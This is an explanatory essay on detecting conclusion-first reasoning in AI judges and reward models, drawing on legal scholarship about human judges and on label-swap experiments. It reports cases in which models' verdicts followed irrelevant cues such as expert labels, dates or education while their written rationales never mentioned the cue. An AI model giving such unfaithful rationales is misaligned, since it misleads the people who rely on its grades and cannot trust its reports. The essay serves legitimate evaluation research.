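# Detecting conclusion-first reasoning in AI judgments and evaluations

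## What conclusion-first reasoning is and how to state it as a testable claim

Conclusion-first reasoning is reasoning whose stated steps justify a verdict that was already fixed and that they could not easily have changed. Lawyers have suspected court judges of it for about a century, and since 2023 AI researchers have raised the same suspicion about language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers and companies now use these models to grade answers and to pick the better of two texts, and readers tend to assume that a model's written reasons explain its decision. That assumption can be tested, but stating it as a testable claim takes some care.

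### The expert label

A language model is asked to pick the better of two answers to a question, A and B, and to give a reason. Answer B is followed by the line "written by an expert". The model picks B and explains that B is clearer. B may be clearer, or the label may have influenced the choice and the model may have cited clarity only because it had to give a reason. The stated reason is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one occurred.

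An AI judge is a language model that grades, compares or decides. Its verdict is its final output, here the preference for B. Its rationale is the set of reasons it states, before or after the verdict. The merits are the features of the two answers that matter for the assigned task, such as correctness and clarity. A cue is a detail that should not affect the verdict, such as the label in this example.

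Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested almost exactly this case in *The Silent Judge*. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of long Reddit explanations, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, choose the better answer in each pair. In one run, the prompt described the first answer as "written by a human expert in the field" and the second as coming from an unknown source. In another, the researchers swapped only the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62 of the 100 pairs when it carried the expert label, and in 44 when the other answer did. This 18-point gap is a verdict shift, the change in verdicts when only the cue changes. The acknowledgement rate, the share of rationales that mention the cue, was zero. GPT-4o's reasons were about qualities of the text such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

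The gap shows that at least 18 of the 100 verdicts followed the label, or more if some pairs moved the opposite way and cancelled out. As many as 82 may have come out the same under either labelling, and in those pairs "clearer" may have been a good reason. The gap is therefore evidence about the judge as a whole, and to learn about a single verdict, an investigator has to swap the labels on that pair.

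*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) later extended the experiment to six AI judges and six kinds of cue. Again, the judges typically never or almost never acknowledged the cues that strongly affected their verdicts.

Conclusion-first reasoning matters more when the AI judge is a reward model, whose grades are used to train another model. (A generative reward model writes a rationale with each grade.) The other model then learns from the preference for B, and therefore from whatever actually caused that preference.

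### Why the order of the words does not show the order of decision

An obvious remedy is to make the judge reason before deciding. Many models already do this by writing a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. A reader who sees three paragraphs of comparison followed by "so B is better" naturally assumes that the comparison produced the verdict.

The verdict may be determined before the model writes any reasons, so the order of the text doesn't show that the reasons led to the verdict. Before each new piece of text, the model uses its weights, a fixed set of numbers learned in training, to compute another large set of numbers, its activations, from all the text so far. Just before the first word of the chain of thought, the activations already depend on the question, both answers and the label. They may already contain enough information to determine the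 verdict, and on easy questions they often do. When they do, the model writes its comparison after the verdict is already determined.

The opposite order, with the verdict before the reason, shows only that the written reason did not produce the verdict, because it had not been written yet. *The Silent Judge* used this order in its prompt, which required a fixed output format with the number of the chosen answer first and the reason second. The reasons could still have been true. A model might weigh clarity in its activations, choose on that basis, write "2", and then correctly report that clarity was the reason. Such a rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the verdict, even though the text itself had no part in determining it.

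### The hunch in court

American lawyers had this argument earlier, about court judges. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) described how he decided hard cases as a federal trial judge in Texas. He read all the material, thought it over, and waited for a hunch about how the case should come out. He wrote that the judge then goes through the available legal categories looking for those that will support that result. In one patent case he did this well enough that both lawyers accepted the outcome, one because he believed in hunches and thought this one was correct, and the other because he believed in logic and found the opinion so logical.

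Hutcheson's hunch came after the evidence, so he was not confessing to bias. He contrasted the lawyer, who keeps only the hunches that help the client, with the judge, who follows the hunch wherever it leads. His opinions came after his conclusions, but those conclusions may have depended entirely on the merits. He also observed that once a case is over, the path that led to the decision is no longer visible, which still matters for anyone who relies on self-reports.

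Jerome Frank's *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) took this as a roughly correct description of how all court judges think, and asked where the hunches come from. Like other legal realists, Frank doubted that legal rules alone explain what courts do. He allowed that rules produce some hunches, but said others come from the judge's private history. A witness's twang or cough may stir a pleasant or painful memory, which may affect how the judge hears, recalls or weighs the testimony.

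Frank's most interesting evidence is a comparison, which he credits to a Professor Tulin, of how different states treated drunk drivers who had run somebody over. Courts in some states held that reckless driving could amount to assault with intent to kill, while courts in others required an actual purpose to kill. The punishments were still about the same, because the courts that stretched the assault law were in states where the penalty for reckless driving was light. Frank concluded that the courts had started from the sentence they thought adequate. The comparison is observational, so other explanations remain possible, but it resembles a good test because the punishments stayed about the same while the legal reasoning differed.

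People who quote Frank tend to leave out his proviso that someone who begins with a conclusion and cannot find acceptable premises for it will drop it and look for another, unless that person is "arbitrary or mad". Reasoning therefore counts as conclusion-first here only if it starts from a conclusion that is also hard to dislodge.

### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom gave the standard reply to the realists in 1961. He distinguished discovery, how a court judge actually reaches a decision, from justification, how the judge publicly shows that the decision is right. According to *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira, 2014), Wasserstrom thought this distinction resolved much of the realists' dispute with the formalists, who pictured legal decision as deduction from rules. In his view, the realists had been studying discovery, while the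 formalists had been studying justification.

Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, describes Martin Golding's later version of the reply, which uses an example from chemistry. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed in front of a fire. Experiments settle whether benzene is a ring, regardless of how he got the idea. Similarly, a court judge may reach a decision by intuition and then test it in the written opinion. Golding granted that it would be unfortunate if a court judge did not sincerely hold the reasons in the opinion, but thought this irrelevant to whether they justify the decision.

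This reply works well for a single grade. Anyone who wants to know whether B is better can reread A and B with the stated reason in mind, wherever the verdict came from. The reply is weaker when there are respectable reasons for both sides. Oldfather points out that law is often unsettled in this way, so a sound-looking opinion may hide a decision that rests on something improper. An AI judge is in the same position when two answers are nearly equal in quality, since a fluent writer can call either of them "clearer" without saying anything false. If the judge could also have justified choosing A, its justification for B is weak evidence that B deserved to win.

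Conclusion-first reasoning also makes the next verdict harder to predict. Oldfather describes a lower court that follows a higher court's published opinions exactly and is still reversed, because the higher court has preferences that its opinions leave out. A developer has the same problem after spending a month making answers clearer for a judge whose verdicts depend on expert labels.

Oldfather also doubts that deciding and justifying are separate events in hard cases. Court judges say of some opinions that "it won't write", meaning that when they try to write the opinion, they find that the authorities support the other side or that an argument that had seemed complete has a gap. Sometimes they then change who wins, but more often they keep the outcome and narrow the rationale. So a written justification tests the verdict only if failing to write it would have changed the verdict.

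### How a tentative verdict reshapes the evidence

In *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (2002), law professor Dan Simon and psychologist Keith Holyoak review a series of their experiments, in which college students judged an invented libel case. Quest, a software company, sued an investor named Smith over a gloomy message he had posted on an internet board shortly before Quest's share price collapsed. The researchers chose six points of dispute with no apparent connection to each other. For example, whether Smith acted out of spite has nothing to do with whether the internet is more like a newspaper (which libel law covers) or a telephone network (which, in the case materials, it does not).

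The students rated these points on a scale from −5 to +5, first as separate questions about other people and companies, before they had heard of Quest, and later as arguments in the case. Verdicts split 26 to 22, so the case was about as ambiguous as the researchers had intended, yet three quarters of the students chose one of the top two of five confidence levels. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, 2 were significantly positive before the students saw the case and 20 were afterwards. Students who decided for Quest now also tended to rate Smith as more spiteful and the internet as more like a newspaper.

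The timing of the shift matters most here. In one version, the researchers told students to wait to decide until another judge had ruled in a related case, and collected an extra round of ratings in the meantime. Most of the shift had already happened by then. Asking the students for a preliminary leaning might have made them feel committed, so Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, asked 25 students for a leaning before the interim ratings and another 25 only after them. The shift appeared in both groups. Three of the 50 later gave a verdict that differed from their leaning. In a further experiment, the researchers told students only to memorise the case, without mentioning a decision, and their ratings still drew together.

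In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) summarized the resulting theory, which he calls coherence-based reasoning. It holds that premises and facts determine the conclusion, and that the emerging conclusion in turn changes how the premises and facts look. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, describes the same two-way influence. The Quest studies used students and a deliberately ambiguous case, which limits what they show about professionals. However, Engel also reports an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which a defendant's irrelevant personal traits strongly influenced real court judges.

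If Simon is right, "decided first, reasoned later" oversimplifies many human decisions. A leaning can form early, influenced by real evidence, and then sway how the person interprets the remaining evidence. The person ends up sincerely holding different reasons from the ones they started with. Participants in the earliest of these experiments had trouble recalling how they had rated the points before deciding, so asking them would not have helped much.

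### Three questions in place of one

Researchers have made this charge against language models since 2023, when Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added features to prompts that biased a model towards a particular answer, for instance by arranging worked examples so that the right option was always "(A)". The models' answers changed, and their chains of thought contained arguments for the new answers but no mention of these features. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats this as the founding demonstration for modern language models, and describes later work in which models built for extended reasoning denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably changed their answers.

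"The model rationalised" is still several claims at once. Let X be the merits, C a cue, R the rationale and V the verdict. In general the rationale depends on the merits and the cue, and the verdict may depend on all three:

$$R = g(X, C), \qquad V = f(X, C, R)$$

with some randomness in both, because models usually pick each next piece of text partly by chance. Three different things can then be asked about the verdict for B.

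**What fixed V?** Hold the answers constant and move the label. The effect of the cue is

$$\Delta_C = P(V{=}B \mid X, \text{label on } B) - P(V{=}B \mid X, \text{label on } A).$$

If this is zero, the label did not affect how often the judge chose B. That alone does not show that the judge decided on the merits, because it might always choose whichever answer comes second. So the investigator also has to hold the label constant and change X, say by putting a factual error into B, and check whether the verdict changes.

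To test whether the label affects the verdict through the rationale (R), we can hold the answers and the label constant and change only the rationale. This only makes sense for a judge that writes its reasons before its verdict. Suppose such a judge has the same figures as in the expert-label experiment, picking B in 62 of 100 pairs when the label is on B and in 44 when it is on A. We then keep the label on B but replace each rationale with the one the judge wrote for the same pair when the label was on A, cut off before the sentence that announces a winner. If the count for B falls to 44, the label's whole effect came through the rationale, and if it stays at 62, none of it did. A count of 53 would suggest about half, although the label and the rationale can also interact, which makes the split less clear.

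**When was V settled?** Stop the reasoning after step *t* and make the judge answer at once. The result is a forced verdict, $V_t$. If the full reasoning has *T* steps, the commitment point is the earliest step from which the forced verdict never again differs from the final one:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : V_s = V_T \text{ for all } s \ge t\,\}.$$

If a judge's forced verdicts over six steps are A, B, A, B, B, B, its commitment point is step four. If the forced verdict is B before the first step and stays B throughout, the commitment point is the start.

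An early commitment point does not by itself show that the later steps could not have changed the verdict. A judge may lean towards B from the outset, check B for errors, find none and stay with B, but it might have switched if it had found one. This is Frank's proviso again. Reasoning is conclusion-first only if there is an early commitment point and the verdict barely changes when somebody changes the rationale.

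That last sentence does not mention the cue. Whether a verdict came first depends on *t\** and R, and C matters only for the separate question of whether something improper produced the verdict. People who accuse a judge, human or artificial, of deciding first and reasoning later usually mean both, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

The investigator also has to decide in advance what counts as a cue. The expert label is a complicated example because, outside an experiment, expert authorship is some evidence that an answer is correct, and a judge that cannot check the chemistry might reasonably rely on it. If the rationale were "B comes from an expert and its central claim is hard to verify", one could argue about whether the instructions allowed that consideration. But authorship cannot make a text clearer, so when the label changes the verdict and the stated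 reason is clarity, the rationale is wrong about what made the difference, even if relying on the label was reasonable.

### Early or late, on the merits or on a cue

Crossing the time of commitment with the cause of the verdict gives four combinations, and only two of them involve bias.

Suppose two answers explain why the Earth has seasons. Answer A attributes them to the Earth's changing distance from the Sun, and answer B to the tilt of its axis. A competent judge may reach its verdict before it writes anything. Moving the expert label doesn't change that verdict, but rewriting B to include A's mistake does. The verdict is correct and unbiased, even though the written reasons came after it. Oldfather accepts that the same happens in easy court cases, where settled law gives a clear answer and the court judge knows it before writing. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties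 of intuition*, goes further and treats good intuition as a skill that repeatedly leads to the correct path. But the reader still loses a safeguard, because if the quick verdict had been wrong, the reasoning that followed might well not have caught it.

When two answers are closely matched, a judge's forced verdict may instead switch between A and B until, partway through its reasoning, the judge identifies a contradiction in A. From then on, the verdict is B. Deleting the passage about the contradiction changes the verdict. Most readers assume that every chain of thought reaches its verdict this way, late and on the merits of the answers.

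In the classic form of the accusation, a label settles the verdict before the reasoning begins, and the judge then calls whichever answer carries the label "clearer". Strohmaier and de Jong (2023), in *Moral Character Judgments and Motivated Cognition in Legal Reasoning*, describe a similar pattern in people, found by Sood and Darley. Participants read about a man who went to the supermarket naked, an act that people in a pretest had seen as harmless but deviant enough to forbid. The researchers told half of the participants that the law may criminalise only what causes harm. Both groups wanted to criminalise the act to the same degree, but the group that had heard about the harm requirement reported more harm. Their reasons changed to meet the requirement while their verdict stayed the same. Frank believed something similar had happened with the drunk drivers, but Sood and Darley tested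 it with an experiment.

The easiest case to overlook is a verdict that forms late but depends on a cue. Suppose a judge starts out undecided between A and B, and the label is on B. The judge calls a technical term in B precise but a similar term in A jargon, and it reads an omission in B as concision but one in A as a gap. After eight such steps, it chooses B. A forced verdict at step three would have been a toss-up, and rewriting the steps would change the outcome, so the judge appears to deliberate honestly on both tests. Only swapping the labels would show that the judge would have chosen A had the label been on A.

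This route is well documented in people. In a 1992 experiment by Alicke, which Strohmaier and de Jong also review, participants read about a driver named John who caused a crash while speeding home. Some read that he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents, and the others that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them. Those who read about the cocaine believed more strongly that John was the primary cause of the accident. His reason for hurrying had no bearing on the physics of the collision, but it changed their intermediate judgment about causation, from which a verdict on liability would then follow logically.

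Simon and Holyoak traced such an influence through a longer chain of inferences. They told some students in the Quest case that Smith had a history of constructive criticism, and others that he had a history of libelling companies. That history is legitimately relevant to his motive. But it also affected the students' views on whether the internet resembles a newspaper and, through that comparison, their views on an unrelated dispute about employee bonuses, six inferential steps away. So the same fact can be part of the merits at one step of an argument and only a cue at the next.

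This is motivated reasoning, which means that something other than the merits of the case steers the reasoning towards a verdict. Strohmaier and de Jong use the term for a process in which people unconsciously prefer one outcome and believe they are being objective. The term can apply to an AI judge without implying that the judge has a preference or is unaware of one. The label only has to shift how the judge weighs the answers. Motivated reasoning can be conclusion-first, as when the label settles the verdict at the outset, but the reasoning in the eight steps above is not.

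*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can act through a chain of thought that never mentions it, so the omission does not prove that the text was irrelevant to the answer. In the expert-label case, a rationale that omits the label might have had no effect on the verdict, or it might be how the label influenced the verdict. Both are problems for someone who wanted a verdict on the merits, but they need different fixes. If the rationale has no effect, asking for longer or more careful reasons achieves nothing. If the label acts by biasing the comparison, hiding the label until the comparison is complete might help a good deal.

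Real verdicts will mostly fall between these four. A judge can start out partly committed to a verdict, and both the merits and the cue can influence the result. A cue probably matters most when the merits are nearly balanced, so passing a test on lopsided pairs, such as the one about the seasons, is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased.

### What each kind of access allows

Which of the three questions an investigator can answer depends on their access to the judge. Someone contesting a grade may have only the rationale. A customer can usually query the judge as often as their budget allows, but fewer customers can edit its reasoning partway through and make it continue from the edited text. An investigator with the model's weights can read its activations directly, typically with a probe, a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from them (here, the coming verdict).

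| Access | Tests | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text only | Check whether the rationale mentions the cue, and whether its reasons would fit the other answer equally well | Whether the judge acknowledges the cue; grounds for suspicion | What fixed the verdict, and when |
| Repeated queries | Move the label and keep the answers; change the answers and keep the label | Whether the cue or the merits move the verdict | Whether the influence ran through the rationale |
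| Control over the reasoning text | Cut the reasoning short and force a verdict; alter or resample steps; tell the judge that it chose the other answer | When the verdict stopped changing; whether it responds to the reasons | Whether a cue was the cause, unless the label also moves |
| The model's weights | Read the coming verdict from the activations with a probe; change the activations and watch the verdict | Whether a verdict is present before the reasoning starts, and whether it influences the final one | Whether merits or cue produced that early verdict, unless the label also moves |

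## Changing a detail that should not matter

Anyone who can query an AI judge repeatedly can run a test like the expert-label experiment by changing only the cue and comparing the verdicts. As Engel explains, in a properly designed experiment any difference between the two conditions must come from the change. Most of the work in such a test is ensuring that nothing else could cause the difference.

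### Running the test

The investigator first needs a cue that the instructions give the judge no reason to consider. The date of a short story, for example, is little evidence of whether the story is good, although the date of an answer about tax law matters because the law may have changed. It helps to write down why the cue is irrelevant before looking at any results, because it is easy to find a reason why it mattered afterwards. Ideally, the cue is also something the judge will encounter in ordinary use, such as the name of the model that wrote an answer or, in safety grading, a remark about the consequences of a bad grade.

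Everything else in the prompt then has to stay the same, down to the punctuation. Marioriyad and colleagues wrote each label as one short sentence with the same structure and always put it in the same place, so that the judges could not be reacting to differences in length or prominence.

Each pair of answers goes to the judge twice, once with the label on the first answer and once with it on the second. Many AI judges favour an answer because of its position, so if the label were always on the first answer, a judge that favours first answers would seem to favour the label. Moving the label while the answers stay in place solves this, because the preference for the first answer is present in both runs and cancels out. But if a judge's position preference is very strong, the label can have little effect, so a thorough investigator also swaps the order of the answers, which makes four prompts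 per pair.

It is also necessary to send the judge exactly the same prompt more than once. A verdict on a close pair can change by chance when nothing in the prompt has. Suppose the label has no effect, and the judge picks the first answer with probability *p* in every run. Two runs then disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p),$$

which is 50 percent for a toss-up and still 18 percent when *p* is 0.9. Without the repeats, an investigator could easily put these disagreements down to the label.

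The model's temperature controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Setting it to zero removes most of this noise, though commercially hosted models can still vary a little. It can also hide a label's effect, because the judge then returns only its most likely output. A label that raised an answer's chance of winning from 55 to 95 percent might not change the verdicts.

Once the runs are in, each pair falls into one of three groups. In some pairs, *a* of them, the judge picks whichever answer carries the label. In *b* pairs it picks whichever answer does not. In the rest it picks the same answer both times. Out of *n* pairs,

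$$\text{gross shift} = \frac{a+b}{n}, \qquad \text{net shift} = \frac{a-b}{n}.$$

Chance disagreements add to *a* as often as to *b*, so they inflate the gross shift but do not change the net shift on average. However, the net shift misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out. An investigator should therefore report both, then read the rationales and count how many mention the cue.

### An example with 200 pairs

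Suppose a judge decides 200 pairs under both labellings. The verdict moves with the expert label in 44 pairs, moves against it in 12, and stays the same in 144. The gross shift is 44 + 12 = 56 pairs, or 28 percent, and the net shift is 44 − 12 = 32 pairs, or 16 percent.

Could chance have produced this? If the label had no pull, each of the 56 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The sign test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

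$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}} = \frac{44-12}{\sqrt{56}} \approx 4.3.$$

A split this lopsided would occur only a few times in 100,000 if the label had no effect. So the label influenced this judge's verdicts, and the net shift suggests that it determined the winner in about one pair in six.

Repeating the prompts helps to explain the 12 contrary verdicts. If the investigator reruns all 200 pairs with the labels unchanged and 24 verdicts change, then noise alone would also change about 24 verdicts after a swap, roughly 12 in each direction. That would account for the 12 verdicts that went against the label and about 12 of the 44 that followed it, leaving about 32 that changed because of the label.

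The investigator reads one rationale for each of the 44 changed pairs and finds that 3 mention the label, an acknowledgement rate of about 7 percent. Even if all 3 belong to the 32 pairs in which the label made the difference, the other 29 rationales left out something that decided the verdict. With only 44 rationales, the judge's underlying rate could plausibly be from 2 to 18 percent, which is still low. The investigator should also read the rationales for the 144 unchanged pairs. If 7 percent of those also mention the label, then a mention is no evidence of whether the label mattered.

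These counts can be used to estimate how often the label changed the verdict, but not to identify which verdicts it changed. For any one answer that lost in the 44 pairs, the chance that the label was to blame is about 32 in 44, or 73 percent. This estimate assumes that all 12 contrary verdicts were noise. If the judge holds experts to a higher standard on some questions, the label may have caused some of those 12 verdicts as well, and then fewer of the 44 were noise.

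Running the judge more times on that one pair would help. Suppose the winning answer wins 17 of 20 runs (85 percent) when it carries the label and 6 of 20 (30 percent) when the other answer does. Then at most 30 of every 85 wins with the label would also have happened with the label on the other answer, so the label was necessary for at least 55 of them, or about 65 percent. These numbers are rough, since there are only 20 runs each way. The extra runs give much better evidence about the pair, but still only a probability that the label was necessary for the particular verdict the judge issued.

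The label may also have influenced the 144 verdicts that did not change. If moving the label raised an answer's chance of winning from 70 to 95 percent, that answer would usually win under both labellings, and the pair would count as unaffected.

### What moved the federal judges

Court judges can't take the test in this form, because a judge who gets the same appeal twice with only the defendant changed will notice. Researchers instead give each judge one version of the case, chosen at random, and compare the groups, so the results can only be about groups of judges. They also use hypothetical decisions because, as Engel points out, experimenting on people with real cases before a court may be neither ethically nor politically feasible.

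*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, mentioned earlier. Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real, lightly edited appeal from an international tribunal. The briefs dealt with one easily understood point of law. The researchers independently varied a weak precedent, which is supposed to matter, and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant, which are not. Law professors asked to predict the outcome expected the precedent to have the larger effect.

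The precedent had no detectable effect on whether the judges affirmed the conviction, but their affirmance rates differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but never mentioned the defendants' characteristics.

This experiment is much more informative because it varied the law as well as the cue. Varying the cue alone would have shown that the stated reasons left out something that affected the decisions. Varying the law showed that the reasons also dwelt on something that had no detectable effect. An appeal court reading those opinions would have had the wrong idea of what to change to get a different result.

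However, Spamann and Klöhn studied only 32 judges. If the judges were split evenly between the defendants, the difference is about 7 judges out of 16. It is statistically significant, but the margin of error is around 30 percentage points either way. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a later experiment in which 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States decided an international criminal appeal and set a prison sentence. A computer randomly gave each judge one of three precedents, a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant, and a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor (a number that might pull the judge's own figure towards it). Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller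 than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant attributes and of the anchor. This ranking agrees with the 2016 result, but because precedent had so little effect, the other influences could be stronger and still be modest.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied what the law required, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule, such as a speed limit, or a standard, such as "drive reasonably", which leaves more to the judge. In an analysis registered in advance, they found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions and at best weak evidence that the law did.

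The 2016 and 2022 findings may be compatible, since an effect of about 20 points would fit both. A comparison with about 30 judges on each side has a margin of error of up to 25 points, so it could easily miss an effect of 15 or 20 points. Sympathy also need not count equally in a war crimes appeal and a dispute about a car accident. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (2017), a review of experiments and field studies, Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges rule more favourably towards litigants they find sympathetic. Sympathy seems likely to influence court judges in some cases, but nobody has established by how much.

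### The same appeal, decided by GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the war crimes experiment with GPT-4o in place of the judges. The model responded strongly to the precedent and not to sympathy for the defendant, the opposite of the human result. None of the various prompts they tried made it decide more like the judges, and they concluded that GPT-4o was a formalist.

Law students had shown the same pattern. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools on the same appeal. The students followed the law and were unmoved by sympathy. They also differed from the judges in their written reasons and in which documents they looked at. The documents they looked at give a rough indication of how each group was thinking that doesn't depend on what they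 wrote afterwards.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a second paper by Posner and Saran, uses the car accident again. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the paper compares GPT-5 with the 61 federal judges, again varying sympathy for the parties and whether the law was a rule or a standard, and GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. If so, sympathy can't have changed any of its verdicts, because any change would have produced an error.

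These experiments give some support to the view that the models decide by legal reasoning, since changing the law changed the verdict. They don't show that the models decide by the reasoning written in their opinions, because nobody changed the written reasons while leaving the law alone. When Posner and Saran swapped the precedent, they changed both what GPT-4o had to decide on and what it had to write about. The precedent may have settled the verdict before the model wrote anything, or the verdict may have depended on the written argument. In either case, we would expect precedent to have a large effect and sympathy to have none.

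Posner made a similar point in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said one obstacle to replacing human judges is that the models produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

A perfect score also suggests that the accident case was easy for GPT-5, which makes it a weak test of any cue. A harder test would start with a case that the model decides about equally often for each party, and then vary sympathy. GPT-4o's training data may have included the 2016 experiment, and the published discussion of it makes clear that the defendant's traits should not matter.

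And sympathy is only one cue. GPT-4o, which ignored it, is the same model that favoured answers with the expert label.

### Six judges and a date

The expert-label result comes from a larger study by Marioriyad and colleagues, who tested six AI judges with labels for a text's source and date and for its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each judge compared 100 pairs of ELI5 explanations and 100 pairs of short creative pieces from the LitBench collection. For the date test, the researchers labeled one text as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels.

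All six judges preferred the text labelled as recent. The shift on the explanations was 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 for GPT-4o, 32 for Qwen3 and 37 for both Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The table gives the shifts on the stories and how often the judges' rationales mentioned the date.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025", stories (points) | Rationales mentioning the date, stories (%) | Rationales mentioning the date, explanations (%) |
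|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 46 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 57 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 3 Haiku's figure means that it chose the story supposedly from 2025 in at least 71 of the 100 pairs. None of its rationales mentioned this.

It is reasonable to consider the date when judging the explanations, because many of the questions are about science and an account from 1950 could be outdated. Gemma and Qwen may have treated the date as a legitimate consideration there, which would explain why they mentioned it in about half of their rationales. Considering the date is hard to justify for fiction. On the stories, the two models almost never mentioned the date, but their judgments shifted nearly as much as they did on the explanations. A judge that mentions a cue in one kind of task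 therefore can't be relied on to mention it in another.

Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift in their methods as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, which is the gross shift. Their tables instead give the net shift, which is the difference between how often the first text wins under one labelling and under the other. In the 200-pair example, suppose the first answer wins both times in 70 of the 144 unchanged pairs. It then wins 114 times with the label and 82 times without it, so the net shift is 32 out of 200, or 16 percent, while the gross shift is 28 percent. Some of the gender results are negative, which confirms that the tables use the net shift, since a share of changed verdicts can't be negative.

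The difference matters for some of their conclusions. They found net shifts between −6 and +4 points for gender labels, and no rationales that mentioned gender, and concluded that the judges were effectively insensitive to it. No judge did have much of an overall preference for men or women. But a judge that favoured the "male" text in 15 pairs and the "female" text in 15 others would also have a net shift of zero, even though it had treated writers in all 30 pairs unfairly.

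The number of verdicts that changed also affects how much confidence the smaller shifts deserve. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, shifted by 9 points on the stories. If 9 verdicts changed, all towards the recent text, the sign test gives a *z* of 3, which is strong evidence. If 25 changed, 17 towards the recent text and 8 away from it, *z* is 1.8, which is not strong evidence. The net shift is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The researchers ran every prompt once at temperature zero, so there is no measure of noise either. The large shifts remain strong evidence, because a net shift of 71 would give a *z* of about 7 even if all 100 verdicts had changed.

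The same caution applies to the reported ranking of sources, which places experts first, followed by humans, language models and unknown sources. The preference for human over machine authorship is clear for some judges, such as Gemma, which shifted by 45 points on the stories. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, the advantage of a language model over an unknown source was only 2 to 4 points. If four verdicts changed, they would all change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

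Education produced the largest effect in the study. On the stories, Qwen shifted by 74 points towards authors labelled as educated. It mentioned education in 13 percent of its rationales there, compared with 76 percent on the explanations. Age labels had smaller effects, up to 29 points on the stories, where no judge mentioned age. Averaged over all judges and cues, the shift was about 23 points on the stories and 18 on the explanations, and judges acknowledged the cue 2 and 10 percent of the time. The larger shift on the stories fits the idea that cues have more influence when there are fewer agreed standards.

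The results for ethnicity show why the two counts have to be read together. The author's supposed ethnicity appeared in 46 percent of Qwen's rationales and 25 percent of Gemma's, but their net verdict shifts were −3 and 0. So a rationale can mention a cue that had no overall effect on the verdicts. A simple count also treats "The author's background makes this more credible," which relies on the label, the same as "regardless of who wrote it," which sets the label aside. It would be better for someone who has not seen the verdict shifts to sort the mentions by whether they rely on the cue, reject it or only repeat it.

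The prompt probably also kept the acknowledgement rates down. Its instructions were to give a "brief explanation" and to consider correctness and clarity, so a judge that followed them would have little space and some reason to discuss correctness and clarity whatever else had influenced it. A longer answer format might raise the rates. The counts can't settle the separate dispute over whether a rationale that leaves out an influential cue is a rationalisation or only incomplete. As in the earlier experiment, the output format put the verdict first, so these results provide little evidence about judges that reason at length before deciding.

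### Later models and larger stakes

Those six judges are all older models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5, called Instant and Thinking. Liu wrote short legal cases, changed one detail in each, and aimed for ten valid answers from each model to each version of a case. The study compares outcomes and does not count acknowledgements.

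In one case, employees accused their company of discrimination, and only the company's prestige varied. All five models awarded more against the prestigious company. ChatGPT 5 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, increased its average award from $13.9 million to $21.8 million, a factor of about 1.6. ChatGPT 5 Instant, DeepSeek and Claude roughly doubled theirs. Gemini tripled its award, from $24.3 million to $74.5 million, which is about the ratio Liu gives for human decisions.

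Gemini's tripling may be mostly noise, though, because it depends heavily on one award. Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The largest must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the other company averaged $24.3 million and so total less than $325 million. Without it, the average against the prestigious company falls to about $47 million and the ratio to 1.9, in line with the other models.

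Prestige may also be relevant to compensation, which can depend on lost earnings, because a model might reasonably assume that a prestigious firm pays higher salaries. The case would have to state equal salaries to rule this out. Without that, the doubling shows that prestige affected the result, but not whether it should have.

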